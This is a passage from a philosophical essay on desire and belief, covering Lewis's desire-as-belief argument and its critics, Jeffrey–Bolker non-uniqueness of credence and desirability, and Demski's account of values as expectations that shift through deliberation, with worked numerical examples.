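Lewis's first paper opens with a university department that must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasant, fair-minded colleague. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe hiring him would be better, all things considered. Lewis's opponent concludes from this that a belief about what is good can move someone to act against her desires.

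Lewis sided with David Hume, who held that beliefs move us only in the service of desires. He replied that some desires are cold. You want to hire the best candidate, even though you take no pleasure in the prospect. But his opponent can accept this and add that a cold desire is nothing more than a belief about what is good, or at least that a rational person cannot have one without the other. Lewis expressed this idea as an equation, now called the desire-as-belief thesis. For every proposition A there is another proposition, "A is good", such that for any rational person

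V(A) = P(A is good).

Credences lie between 0 and 1, so we have to rescale desirabilities to the same range. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, stress that the thesis is about rational people, since most of us sometimes want things we believe to be bad. They also point out that "good" can mean whatever one's theory of value requires, including "satisfies my own desires". Someone who thinks that all value depends on what people want could therefore hope that the thesis is true.

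### Why goodness would have to be independent of truth

Suppose Ruth has a credence of .5 that her school will merge with a neighbouring one. The governors examine such plans carefully, so her credence that the merger is good is .9 if it goes ahead and .3 if it does not. Her overall credence that it is good is therefore .6.

A rumour then raises her credence in the merger to .8. If her conditional credences stay the same, Jeffrey's rule makes her credence that the merger is good (.8 × .9) + (.2 × .3) = .78.

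But the desirability of the merger should not have changed. Jeffrey's formula averages the values of the ways the merger could go ahead, weighted by Ruth's credences conditional on its going ahead, and the rumour did not change those credences. Lewis also assumed that the most specific possibilities keep their values when a person's beliefs change. V(A) is therefore the same before and after the rumour, and it can't equal both .6 and .78.

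To avoid such a mismatch, "A is good" must be as probable given A as given not-A, so that changing the credence in A does not change the credence in "A is good". The thesis therefore requires A and "A is good" to be independent.

Lewis's 1988 proof, which he later called "needlessly complicated", also used Jeffrey's rule. His 1996 version takes the extreme case in which the person becomes certain of A. Her new credence that A is good is then her old P(A is good given A). Her desire for A is supposed to be the same as before, so this new credence must equal her old P(A is good).

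### Four equally likely cells

At any one time, Ruth can treat whether the schools merge as independent of whether merging would be good. If she knows nothing about the governors, she might consider all four combinations equally likely. A colleague whom she trusts completely then tells her, "If the schools don't merge, they will miss out on something good." Ruth conditionalizes on this statement, which, taken strictly, rules out only the combination in which the schools do not merge and merging would not be good.

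| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The schools merge, and merging is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The schools merge, and merging is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They don't merge, and merging would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They don't merge, and merging would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the remark, her credence that merging is good was 1/2, whether or not we suppose that the schools merge. Afterwards it is 2/3, but conditional on the merger it is still 1/2, so the two propositions are no longer independent.

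According to the thesis, she should now give the merger a desirability of 2/3. But her colleague told her nothing about what the merger will be like if it happens. The first two rows are still equally likely, so the merger's desirability, which is the average over them, should still be 1/2. If she later learns that the merger will go ahead, her credence that it is good will fall from 2/3 to 1/2. The thesis implies that she must then want it less merely because she has learned that it will happen.

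*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) gets the same result with a different piece of news. If Ruth learned that the first row was false, her credence that merging is good would be 1/3, but her credence that it is good conditional on the merger would be 0. The problem doesn't arise for someone who is already certain whether A is true or whether it is good, but a theory of desire has to cover people who are uncertain about both. Horacio Arló Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi published a related result in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), whose title states the conclusion.

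### What the argument refutes

Lewis showed that three claims cannot all be true of someone with ordinary uncertainties. The first is that there is one fixed proposition "A is good" for each A, and the thesis holds before and after every update. The second is that a rational person may update by conditionalization or Jeffrey's rule. The third, which Bradley and List call invariance, is that learning that A is true does not change its desirability. Lewis chose to give up the thesis. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that it doesn't help to say that desires only roughly match beliefs about goodness, or are proportional to them, because the gap between the two can be large in either direction.

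Ruth can still have beliefs about what is good, and her desires can still depend on them. Lewis's argument refutes one equation for how they depend on them, and that equation would be faulty even if nobody ever updated. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two of your friends fall overboard. You are nearly certain that it would be good to save the first, and you consider it about twice as desirable to save both. If desirability is a credence, your credence that saving both is good must be nearly 2. But credences cannot exceed 1, so you could be no more than about half sure that saving the first friend is good. With six friends in the water, you could be no more than about 1/6 sure.

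The trouble here is that the thesis recognises only "good" and "not good", and so has to use degrees of confidence as a substitute for degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person instead desires a thing to the degree that she expects it to be good. In symbols,

V(A) = the sum, over the degrees of goodness i, of i × P(the world is good to degree i, given A).

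If we replace degrees of goodness with Ruth's value hypotheses, her expected value for a career is the sum, over the hypotheses, of P(hypothesis given the career) times the career's score on that hypothesis. This is Jeffrey's averaging formula, so it cannot conflict with his theory. Broome thought Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept the idea and argue instead about what makes a world good.

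The words "given the career" are essential. When Ruth compared teaching with law, we weighted the scores by her unconditional credences in the two hypotheses. This gives the same result as weighting by her credences given the career only if her choice of career is no evidence about what she values. Suppose she gives each hypothesis a credence of 1/2, is equally likely to teach or not, and treats the two questions as independent. Teaching scores 2 if she values winning and 10 if she values explaining, so it is worth 6. She then learns that she will teach or that she values explaining, or both.

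Her credence that she values explaining rises to 2/3. If we use plain credences as weights, teaching is now worth (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 10) = 7.3. If we use credences conditional on teaching, it is still worth 6. The plain version therefore fails as a formula for Jeffrey's V, just as the desire-as-belief thesis did, but the conditional version does not.

Ruth can still use the plain version if she accepts causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause and not by what it merely indicates. Becoming a teacher would not cause her to value explaining. The theory allows an act's value to change when she learns that she will perform it, so its value may fall from 7.3 to 6 without contradiction. Lewis preferred causal decision theory for choosing acts. According to Hájek and Pettit, he applied his argument to Jeffrey's V because he thought it was the right measure of how desirable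 a state of affairs is.

The conditional version may face other difficulties. In *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen shows that Broome's thesis and three further conditions, which he considers reasonable, can all hold only in trivial cases. Someone who uses expected value over value hypotheses must therefore be prepared to reject at least one of those conditions. The four-cell example, however, gives her no reason to change her formula.

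### Conditional credence in goodness

The philosopher Huw Price suggested a smaller repair, replacing the credence in the thesis with a conditional one:

V(A) = P(A is good, given A).

In the merger case, both sides are 1/2 before and after the colleague's remark. In his second paper, Lewis objected that this version turns out to be a different view, on which there is a single proposition G, "something objectively good happens", and V(A) is always P(G given A). He did not claim there that this version is inconsistent.

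We can see why by applying Price's equation to a completely specific possibility. Supposing that it is actual settles every question, including whether it is good, so its desirability must be 1 or 0. Let G be the proposition that one of the possibilities worth 1 is actual. The averaging formula then gives V(A) = P(G given A) for every A. Ruth therefore wants things only as signs of G. If the same propositions about goodness apply to everyone, any two rational people with the same credences must have the same desires. Lewis accepted the logic of this, but called it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". He was looking for a view on which beliefs fix a person's desires without making all equally informed people want the same things.

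Campbell (2017) replies in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that G could differ from person to person. Ruth might judge everything by whether people come to understand things, and her brother by whether there is music in the house. This avoids the unwelcome agreement, but it makes it harder to reduce desires to beliefs. Ruth and her brother could have identical credences and still want different things because their standards differ, and that looks very much like a difference in basic desires. If Ruth's standard changed, no rule for updating credences would describe the change.

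Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof begs the question. He derives from the thesis and invariance that the credence in "A is good" must always equal the conditional credence that something good happens, given A. Conditionalizing on A again does not change a credence that is already conditional on A, so independence could never fail. He concludes that the four cells misrepresent "A is good" as a region that merely overlaps A.

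But "A is good" would then have to be a proposition whose credence always matches a conditional credence. Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can do this except in trivial cases, when he was arguing against the idea that the probability of "if A, then B" is P(B given A). Campbell accepts that Lewis could reply this way, but calls it a different argument and notes that the 1976 result is controversial. Even so, Campbell's derivation seems to make the thesis harder to defend, because it commits the thesis to a kind of proposition that may not exist.

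### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proofs but point out that they depend on the order of two phrases. The thesis is that there is one proposition "A is good" that works for every state of mind. One could claim instead that for every state of mind there is some proposition "A is good" that works, possibly a different one for each. After the colleague's remark, Ruth's credence in the proposition she used to express by "the merger is good" is 2/3. If those words now express a different proposition, in which her credence is 1/2, the equation still holds.

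Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy. Ruth will usually have a credence of 1/2 in some proposition, but nothing makes that proposition a claim about the merger's goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several familiar theories of ethics imply that the meaning does shift. On the view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "the merger is good" means "I approve of the merger", so what would make it true depends on the speaker's attitudes. Similarly, some philosophers hold that the right act is the one with the greatest expected good, given the agent's own credences, so the claim that an act is right changes when those credences change.

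These theories allow the equation to hold, but they do not ensure that degrees of desire match credences. Someone who only moderately wants a merger may be certain that she approves of it, so her credence in "I approve of the merger" would be 1.

Another problem, which Hájek and Pettit discuss, is that disagreement becomes hard to explain. If Ruth calls the merger good and her brother denies it, she reports her approval and he reports his disapproval, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds will take a difference in attitudes as a sign that at least one of them has gone wrong, so they still have something to discuss. This reply is more convincing for "right" than for "good", because a difference in credences often means that somebody lacks information.

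The same problem arises within one person's life, where it matters more for a theory of changing values. If Ruth called the merger good in June and denies it in July, she has not contradicted herself. Nor can we say that her credence in its goodness fell, because her June and July credences are in different propositions. Neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule determines which proposition "good" should pick out next.

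### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List keep the meaning of "good" fixed and restrict what a person can learn. They describe each possible world by a factual state, which might include all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which settles what is good. They suppose that the person's credence in a world is her credence in its factual state times her credence in its evaluative state. "The schools merge" is purely factual and "merging is good" is purely evaluative, so the two are independent and remain so when she learns any further fact. The thesis and invariance are therefore consistent when restricted to factual propositions. The colleague's remark does not count against this, because it mixes a fact with an evaluation.

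The model proves that there are consistent cases that Lewis overlooked, but Ruth could not use it to find out what is valuable. Her boredom at the law firm is a fact, so it could not alter her credence in any purely evaluative proposition, and neither could the guilt that Vallinder treats as a possible sign of wrongdoing. Bradley and List do not claim that we can always separate facts from values in this way, and they recommend giving up invariance where the two are correlated. If the governors approve only sensible mergers, Ruth should think more highly of the merger when she learns that they have approved it.

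That seems right as a description of her opinion of the merger, which rises from .6 to .9 in the original example. It is less clear that her desire for it should rise. In Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how good the news of the merger would be, and Ruth already knew that if this news came, the merger would probably be good, so its desirability was .9 before she heard anything. Giving up invariance for this reason requires measuring desire by something other than news value.

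Bradley and Stefánsson also object that Jeffrey's own theory contradicts invariance. When Ruth became certain that she would take the rural post, its desirability fell from 1.8 to 0, the value of a tautology. Lewis had defended invariance by saying that a completely specific possibility includes the truth about what is good, so no change of opinion could alter its value. For example, he imagined a possibility in which pain was the only good and everyone was about to suffer it forever. He wrote that he would value that possibility highly, although he gave it almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to include a verdict on its own goodness, and that someone can believe in truths about what is good without accepting propositions of that kind.

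Their objection to invariance is correct if we keep the tautology's value constant, as Jeffrey did, but it does not make the original thesis defensible. Every certainty then has the value of a tautology, so the thesis would require Ruth's credence that the merger is good, once she was certain of the merger, to equal her credence that a flood is good, once she was certain of the flood. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by letting the contents of claims about goodness change, as Hájek and Pettit do. In their version, the change can be harmless. When Ruth became certain of taking the post, the value of every possibility still open to her fell by 1.8, so "good to degree 2" came to cover different possibilities, but their order did not change.

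### The same test applied to chance

Lewis objected that a person who satisfies the thesis now may no longer satisfy it after a permissible update. In *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis* (2013), Nissan-Rozen argues that this reason would also count against one of Lewis's own best-known proposals, the Principal Principle, which connects credences with objective chances. For example, on the supposition that the chance of heads is .8, a rational person's credence in heads should be .8. Nissan-Rozen shows that a person who satisfies this principle may violate it after updating by Jeffrey's rule.

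A coin toss illustrates how it can fail. Suppose Ruth is equally confident that, just before the toss, the chance of heads was .8 and that it was .2, so her credence in heads is .5. She sees the coin land on the far side of a dim room and raises this credence to .9. By Jeffrey's rule, she multiplies her credence in each possibility where the coin landed heads by 1.8 and in each where it landed tails by .2.

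| Possibility | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance .8, heads | .40 | .72 |
| Chance .8, tails | .10 | .02 |
| Chance .2, heads | .10 | .18 |
| Chance .2, tails | .40 | .08 |

After the glimpse, her credence in heads given that the chance was .8 is .72/.74, or about .97, so her credences no longer satisfy the Principal Principle.

Few people would reject the principle because of this case, and Lewis handled cases like it by restricting the principle to people whose evidence is "admissible", meaning roughly that it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. Evidence from looking at the coin is not admissible. However, Lewis defined admissibility for propositions, so he would need to extend the restriction to changes of credence that have no stated evidence behind them.

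If Lewis may do that, defenders of the desire-as-belief thesis may ask for a similar restriction, and Bradley and List's model provides one by admitting only factual evidence. So Nissan-Rozen is right that failing after some update doesn't by itself discredit a principle. But the restriction is much less limiting for chance. A person forecasting rain seldom has evidence about tomorrow's weather that bypasses its chance, whereas much of Ruth's evidence about what is worth wanting comes from facts such as her boredom at the firm.

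## Values as expectations that can shift without evidence

Lewis argued against identifying a desire with a credence that something is good. Abram Demski connects desires and beliefs more loosely. He treats a person's values as expectations, but says they need not be expectations of any proposition or utility function. He also allows them to change as the person thinks, even if she observes nothing new.

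He reaches this view through two arguments. In *Radical Probabilism* he argues that a coherent person may make what he calls fluid updates, changes of credence that need not be rigid and that she could not have planned. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) he argues that an agent can have coherent expectations of value without having a utility function. If both arguments are right, a person's values can move as freely as her credences. They become something like market prices for events, constrained mainly by the expectation condition, which requires today's price to equal today's expectation of tomorrow's price.

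Suppose Ruth values a year abroad at 6. She spends an evening thinking about it, hears no news, and now values it at 9. Demski's account allows this, provided she did not expect her valuation to rise. If she thought beforehand that there was a 1/4 chance of ending at 9, her value in the remaining cases had to average 5, since (1/4 × 9) + (3/4 × 5) = 6.

### Events instead of worlds

Demski calls the view he opposes "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns each world a number. A computer with a full description of a world could calculate this number to any desired precision. The value of a less specific event, such as Ruth's year abroad, is the average value of the worlds in which it happens.

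Jeffrey's theory doesn't need possible worlds, because a person assigns desirabilities directly to events. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's outcomes, a refreshing swim with friends. How much you want the swim depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp, and how bad a swim with cramp would be depends on how likely you would then be to drown. Under Ethan Bolker's axioms for Jeffrey's theory, we can divide every proposition further in this way, so we never reach an outcome whose value is independent of probabilities. Broome grants that complete possible worlds could plausibly be such outcomes, but Bolker's axioms exclude them.

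If complete worlds had values, we could call those a person's basic values and attribute every other shift in what she values to her credences. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, similarly suggests factoring out the effect of belief by looking at maximally specific propositions. But on Bolker's axioms, there are no maximally specific propositions.

Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations about events. One reader objected that when he judges an action, he does think separately about what might happen and how good it would be. Another said that his own changes of heart feel like discoveries about what an action leads to, even when an observer would say his values had changed.

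Demski also has a more technical argument. Suppose your utility is 10 if you ever push a certain button, no matter when, and −10 if you never do. A program that searches a record of your days for a push will stop if it finds one, but otherwise it will search forever. So no program can calculate the utility of every world, and reductive utility rules out this preference even though it is easy to understand.

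The expected value can be much easier to calculate. Suppose you give a credence of 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. The prospect is worth 0 at first. After one day without a push, your credence that you will ever push it is 1/3, and the prospect is worth about −3.3. After two days these figures are 1/5 and −6. You can keep updating them without evaluating a complete world. (You would do better to push the button at once, for a certain 10.)

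The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought this case was weak. One of her objections was that the expectation can be as hard to calculate as the utility function. Suppose somebody picks a program at random, and you push the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. No computer can calculate the probability that you will ever push the button, even though it is possible to simulate this day by day.

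Demski could reply that a logical inductor doesn't need this probability, only prices that no efficient trader can exploit. But such prices offer little protection here. He concedes that if waiting has some benefit, a logical inductor could put off pushing the button forever, confident every day that it would push it eventually.

Kosoy also finds utility functions like this one strange, because there may be no best plan. If each day's delay brought a small bonus, it would always be better to push the button a day later, but never pushing it would be worst. Demski answered that he wanted a theory broad enough to allow preferences that people might really have.

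Demski and Kosoy agreed about one problem with reductive utility. If utility is a function of physical configurations, an agent has to redefine its values whenever physicists revise their account of what things are made of. Demski's solution is to let the agent value tables and people in their own right. Kosoy replied that an agent can do this with a utility function defined over the familiar things it cares about. She added that Jeffrey's theory offers at most a hint of a solution until somebody specifies the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities respond to observations. This seems right, because Jeffrey's averaging formula constrains desirabilities only at one time, and Demski has to get the rest from a theory of how expectations change.

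### One ranking, many descriptions

Another reason for Demski to start from Jeffrey's theory is that a person's preferences between propositions need not determine how much of her attitude is belief and how much is desire.

Suppose Nora cares only about whether the local racecourse stays open. She has a credence of .5 that it will, and assigns a desirability of +1 to its staying open and −1 to its closing. Someone else has a credence of .75 that it will stay open and .25 that it will close, and assigns these outcomes desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. If the two people have the same credences conditional on each outcome, they rank every proposition in the same order.

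| Proposition | Nora's credence | Nora's desirability | The other credence | The other desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racecourse stays open | .50 | 1 | .75 | .67 |
| A rich man joins its board | .40 | .50 | .50 | .40 |
| It snows at Christmas | .30 | 0 | .30 | 0 |
| The grandstand roof leaks | .40 | −.50 | .30 | −.67 |
| The racecourse closes | .50 | −1 | .25 | −2 |

Here Nora gives a rich man joining the board a probability of .6 if the racecourse is to survive and .2 if it is to close. She gives the leak a probability of .2 if the racecourse is to survive and .6 if it is to close, and snow a probability of .3 either way.

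The ranking stays the same because credence times desirability is the same in both descriptions. For the first cell, .5 × 1 = .75 × 2/3, and for the second, .5 × −1 = .25 × −2. Only the credences we divide by differ. If V is Nora's desirability for a proposition, the other person's is V/(1 + V/2), which increases with V.

Broome states the general result, which Bolker proved. Take any credences and desirabilities that fit a person's preferences, and choose four numbers a, b, c and d. The following will fit equally well:

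new P(A) = P(A) × [cV(A) + d]

new V(A) = [aV(A) + b] / [cV(A) + d].

The numbers must satisfy three conditions: ad − bc is positive, cV + d equals 1 for a tautology, and cV(A) + d is positive for every A. If we keep the desirability of a tautology at 0, then b = 0 and d = 1. Nora's case has a = 1 and c = 1/2, but any c between −1 and 1 would have worked. Her preferences are therefore compatible with any credence strictly between 0 and 1 that the racecourse will stay open.

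In *probability is real and value is complex*, Demski presents Scott Garrabrant's idea for picturing this. We draw each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is the event's credence and whose height is its credence times its desirability, so the arrow's slope is the event's desirability. To combine two incompatible events, we add their arrows. If we rotate all the arrows by the same angle, without letting any point to the left, their order by slope stays the same, although the events' credences and desirabilities change.

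His example shows how odd the new descriptions can be. A traveller at a fork thinks she is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+.5) and the left path to a swamp (−.5). She has not yet chosen a path, and gives each of the four combinations of world and path a credence of .25. Going left has a desirability of .25 and going right −.25, so she should go left.

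With c = −1/2, the credences are .125 for the city, .375 for the bandits, .3125 for the swamp and .1875 for the village. Going left is still better, at about .29 against −.22 for going right. But given that she goes left, the probability that she is in Right World is now about .71, as if her choice were evidence about which world she was already in.

A reader objected that the traveller knows her choice has no bearing on this. Demski agreed that the correlation is weird, but said that it follows from the axioms. The reader's objection can be taken further. Her choice and the world are independent only under the original description, so if we may consult her opinion about whether they are independent, we can tell which description in the family is correct.

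*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists assumptions that restore uniqueness in general. One is that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. With c = 1/2, a proposition with a desirability of −3 would have its credence multiplied by −1/2, and credences cannot be negative. Every other c except 0 would also make some credence negative. The other assumptions add judgements that one proposition is more probable than another or that two are equally probable. For example, if Nora says that the leak and the rich man's joining are equally likely, c must be 0.

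Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, point out drawbacks of these remedies. They find the assumption of unlimited desirability artificial and object that it concerns the numbers, when it should concern the preferences those numbers represent. Broome also finds it unclear what would be special about such preferences. Adding judgements of comparative probability, as Joyce (1999) does, means giving up the traditional project of deriving a person's beliefs from her preferences alone.

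Despite that drawback, the distinction seems worth keeping for anyone who wants to know whether a person's values have changed. Without it, Nora could move from the first description to the second, becoming more hopeful about the racecourse and more afraid of losing it, and we couldn't tell from her preferences. Demski wants to do without the distinction where he can. He says the main point of his post was that we can think of agents as having "expected value estimates for everything without having a utility function anywhere".

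Market prices don't automatically separate probabilities from values. Readers of the post compared it with finance, where the probabilities traders infer from prices can differ from anyone's credences. Suppose a householder pays 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if her cellar floods. She may think a flood is 30 per cent likely, or she may think it is 20 per cent likely and expect a dollar to be worth 1.5 times as much to her if it happens.

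### What has a price

The expectation condition does not hold for desirability as Jeffrey defines it. Suppose the weather on Saturday is equally likely to be dry or wet, and Ruth will see a reliable forecast tomorrow. Her credence that she will go to the fair is .9 if it is dry and .1 if it is wet. Going is worth 10 to her in dry weather and −10 in wet. Given that she goes, the probability of dry weather is .9, so going has a desirability of (.9 × 10) + (.1 × −10) = 8. But after she sees the forecast, its desirability will be either 10 or −10, with equal probability, so she now expects it to be 0.

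Ruth hasn't made a mistake, and tomorrow she will conditionalize on the forecast. The 8 is an average over the cases in which she goes to the fair, and the 0 is an average over all cases. If we keep the zero point of the scale fixed, the quantity that satisfies the condition is credence times desirability. Today it is .5 × 8 = 4. Tomorrow it will be .9 × 10 = 9 or .1 × −10 = −1, which also average 4. A trader would quote this amount for a contract that delivers the value of the fair if Ruth goes and is void if she stays at home. A market in values should therefore trade contracts like this one.

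London and Mohseni apply the condition to desirability itself, but for a narrower purpose. They model someone who thinks about an act in more detail before choosing, and require the act's present desirability to equal her expectation of its desirability after reflection. This is safe if reflection does not make the act more likely just when it makes it more attractive.

In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. At first, each considers sharing it no better than fighting over it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. On reflection, they realise there are two ways to share: each can get the part they want, or each can get the other part. Suppose each had valued sharing at 0, the average of getting the part they want (+2) and getting the other part (−2). They can now choose the division worth 2 to each.

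London and Mohseni prove a general version of this for a single agent. If she satisfies their condition and is uncertain how reflection will turn out, she should expect to gain by reflecting, as long as reflection is free. The gain comes from being able to choose the best part of a bundle instead of accepting its average. Deliberation can therefore be worthwhile under their condition. Ruth can expect to choose better after an evening's thought without expecting to think more highly of any particular option.

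### A ticket that loses value overnight

The expectation condition for beliefs rests on a betting argument, so we can ask whether a similar argument works for values. Nora values a ticket to next month's opera at $60 today and expects to value it at $50 tomorrow. A trader sells it to her for $60. If she does value it at exactly $50 tomorrow, he buys it back at that price, and she has lost $10 and has no ticket.

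Even if she is unsure how much she will value the ticket tomorrow, the trader can guarantee himself $10 with the bookie's scheme from the racecourse case. Today he sells her the ticket for $60. He also pays her $50, the amount she expects it to be worth to her tomorrow, and in return she promises to pay him whatever it turns out to be worth to her then. Tomorrow he buys the ticket back for exactly what she owes him.

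When applied to values, the scheme needs the extra assumption that a dollar is worth the same to Nora on both days. If she remembers by tomorrow that her rent is due, her price in dollars may fall even if she is just as keen on the opera.

An agent that plans ahead can avoid this loss by refusing the trade. Before Nora pays $60, she can foresee that she will sell the ticket tomorrow for about $50, so she declines because she would lose about $10. She can do this without changing how much she values the ticket now. She would still pay $60 if the trader were leaving town tonight, or if a friend would lock the ticket away until the performance. Otherwise she may have to go without a ticket she now wants, but nobody can make her lose money for certain.

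Foresight can also help Nora avoid a loss when her beliefs change, just as it can when her values change. If she expects her credence that the racecourse will close to fall from .6 to .5, she can foresee that she would sell the betting ticket back at a loss, and decline to buy it. In both cases, the trades show only that her prices on the two days differ, as with Christensen's married couple.

The cases differ in what remains after she has refused. Nora still has a credence of .6 that the racecourse will close, and she still expects a week's thought to lower it to .5. Both credences are estimates of the same thing, whether the racecourse will close. A ticket on its closing will pay either $1 or nothing, and one of the two numbers will turn out to have been closer. If she regards the later credence as the better estimate, she has no reason to wait a week before adopting it.

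Whether this is true of the opera ticket depends on why her price will fall. Suppose $60 is her estimate of how much she will enjoy the evening, and she expects the first reviews to be bad when they come out tomorrow. Both prices are then estimates of her enjoyment on the night, so she should lower her price to $50 now.

Suppose instead that she loves grand spectacle and is halfway through a book that she expects to convert her to plainer music. Tomorrow's price will then reflect different tastes. The performance may bore her, but this will not show that $60 was a mistake, because by her present standards anyone bored by the opera is missing something good. Her two valuations are not estimates of the same thing, and no later event can settle which was right.

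### What could replace settlement

The performance would settle the matter if a ticket were worth whatever the evening is worth to the person in the seat. This is plausible for an opera, but it is a view about what matters, and the betting argument does not support it. It also does not apply to values that have nothing to do with a later experience. If Nora leaves money in her will to repair a chapel, for example, she won't be alive to find out whether she likes the result.

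We could also test Nora's valuations for something like calibration, by checking whether the things she values at $60 are worth $60 to her on average a year later. But a man who never reconsiders his values would pass this test perfectly. If he were equally stubborn about the weather, his forecasts would soon be wrong, but no comparable outcome would show that his values were wrong.

Convergence faces a similar difficulty. If Nora's price for a plot in the village graveyard keeps swinging between $40 and $60, a trader can repeatedly buy it from her at $40 and sell it back at $60. This resembles the money pump against beliefs that never settle, but Nora can stop trading as soon as she notices the pattern. In Demski's coin example, the agent also had a better price available, because it would have predicted the tosses better with a credence near .5. A steady price of $50 for the plot would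 save Nora money, but it wouldn't be a better prediction of anything.

Mathematics is a more promising model for Demski. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute, but their logical connections to provable sentences constrain those probabilities. Jeffrey's formula similarly ties the value of a year abroad to the values of the ways it might go. But the formula has no counterpart to theorems, which fix some probabilities from outside, so someone who wanted pain as much as the rest of us want pleasure could still satisfy it.

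Demski's version of his theory for logical inductors does have such a counterpart. It replaces the utility function with a "logically uncertain variable", a mathematically defined quantity that the reasoner may never finish calculating. The reasoner chooses actions by their expected effect on this quantity, and a new proof about it can change a valuation without any observation. But all the valuations are then estimates of the same quantity, which the definition fixes from the start. When they change, the reasoner is learning what its values imply, which is closer to self-discovery than to a change in basic values. The expectation condition is therefore easiest to defend in this version, which is also the least radical form of Demski's proposal.

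### The endpoint of deliberation

In his discussion with Kosoy, Demski suggested that we can think of human values as the endpoint of philosophical deliberation about values, with logical induction as a model of the deliberation. Nobody has to define this endpoint in advance. A computer might be able to approach it through estimates that eventually settle, without ever being able to calculate how close they are. If Ruth's values today and tomorrow are both estimates of where her deliberation will end, she should not expect tomorrow's to differ from today's in a particular direction.

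Kosoy was not convinced that logical induction is the right framework. She could fairly easily imagine having a fixed utility function, apart from some inconsistency in how she discounts the future. She also thought that human values might be more or less fixed, and that people might deliberate about philosophy largely for show, because it is useful in their dealings with each other. On that view, Ruth's values already exist, and her deliberation may have little to do with them. Demski replied that his picture is compatible with a fixed utility function, which could be what deliberation converges to. But he doubted that this is the best way to think about people in general, since our reasoning did not evolve to arrive at a utility function that was already set.

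They also disagreed about whether a theory of rationality should describe this process at all. Demski imagined someone who sees the world partly as a classical economist and partly as a hippie, and who tries to reconcile what each perspective values. He thought this philosophical work might never be finished. Kosoy saw no reason for a natural mathematical theory to cover it. She preferred to treat people's values as changing over time in ways we have to learn by observation and can't derive from principles of rationality. Neither offered much evidence about how people change. But Kosoy's position does explain why the betting argument gave so little guidance about the opera ticket. If a change of taste is just something that happens to Nora, its expected size has no reason to be zero.

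The endpoint is most plausible as a target when deliberation makes existing values more precise. London and Mohseni restrict their model to such cases, which they distinguish from experiences that transform a person. The arborist wanted a way to propagate a rare tree before he thought about the seeds, so both at first and later, he valued sharing by how well it would serve that aim.

Elsewhere, the argument may be circular. If Ruth's valuations stay within fixed limits and satisfy the expectation condition, then by the martingale convergence theorem she is certain that they will settle. But the endpoint was supposed to explain why she should satisfy the condition. If she doesn't already satisfy it, she can't use the theorem to establish that there is an endpoint to estimate.

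Deliberation may also have more than one possible endpoint. Suppose Nora now values the repair of the chapel at $50, and thinks her deliberation is equally likely to end at $90 or at $10, depending on which of two books she reads first. Her valuation satisfies the expectation condition, since $50 is the average of the two endpoints. If she were instead judging whether the racecourse will close, a credence of .5 would be a reasonable estimate in the same position, and one of the two endpoints would be closer to the truth. But she would not value the chapel at $50 at either endpoint, and further thought might never show her that she had read the wrong book first.

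## When to trust a future belief or a future value

Nora could end up valuing the chapel repair at $90 or at $10, depending on which book she reads first. She might wonder whether either later opinion should influence her now. Self-trust requires her to adopt a later opinion as soon as she supposes that she will hold it, but this can be a mistake even for ordinary factual beliefs.

### A pill and a forgotten dinner

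Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, criticised self-trust and the betting arguments for it. Suppose Nora expects to take a pill tomorrow that makes people confident they can fly. Self-trust requires her to be 99 per cent sure now that she can fly, on the supposition that she will be 99 per cent sure of it after taking the pill. But the pill would give anyone this confidence, so even on that supposition she should stay almost certain that she can't fly.

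The pill damages Nora's thinking, but Talbott (1991) pointed out in *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology* that ordinary forgetting causes the same trouble. Suppose Nora is certain that she is eating spaghetti tonight. In a year she will have forgotten this dinner. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so her credence that she ate it on this date will be about .1. That will be sensible for someone who can't remember, but she has no reason to adopt that credence tonight. The case also violates the expectation condition, since she rightly has a credence of 1 now but expects it to be about .1 in a year.

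*Superconditioning* (2024) reports wide agreement that self-trust does not hold in general, because forgetting, manipulation and misinformation can all change a person's credences. Philosophers therefore often restrict it to cases where someone gains information. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) keeps the forward-looking principle for learning and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting and other changes for the worse. For example, if Nora reads tonight's diary entry next year, it would be natural for her to defer to her earlier self.

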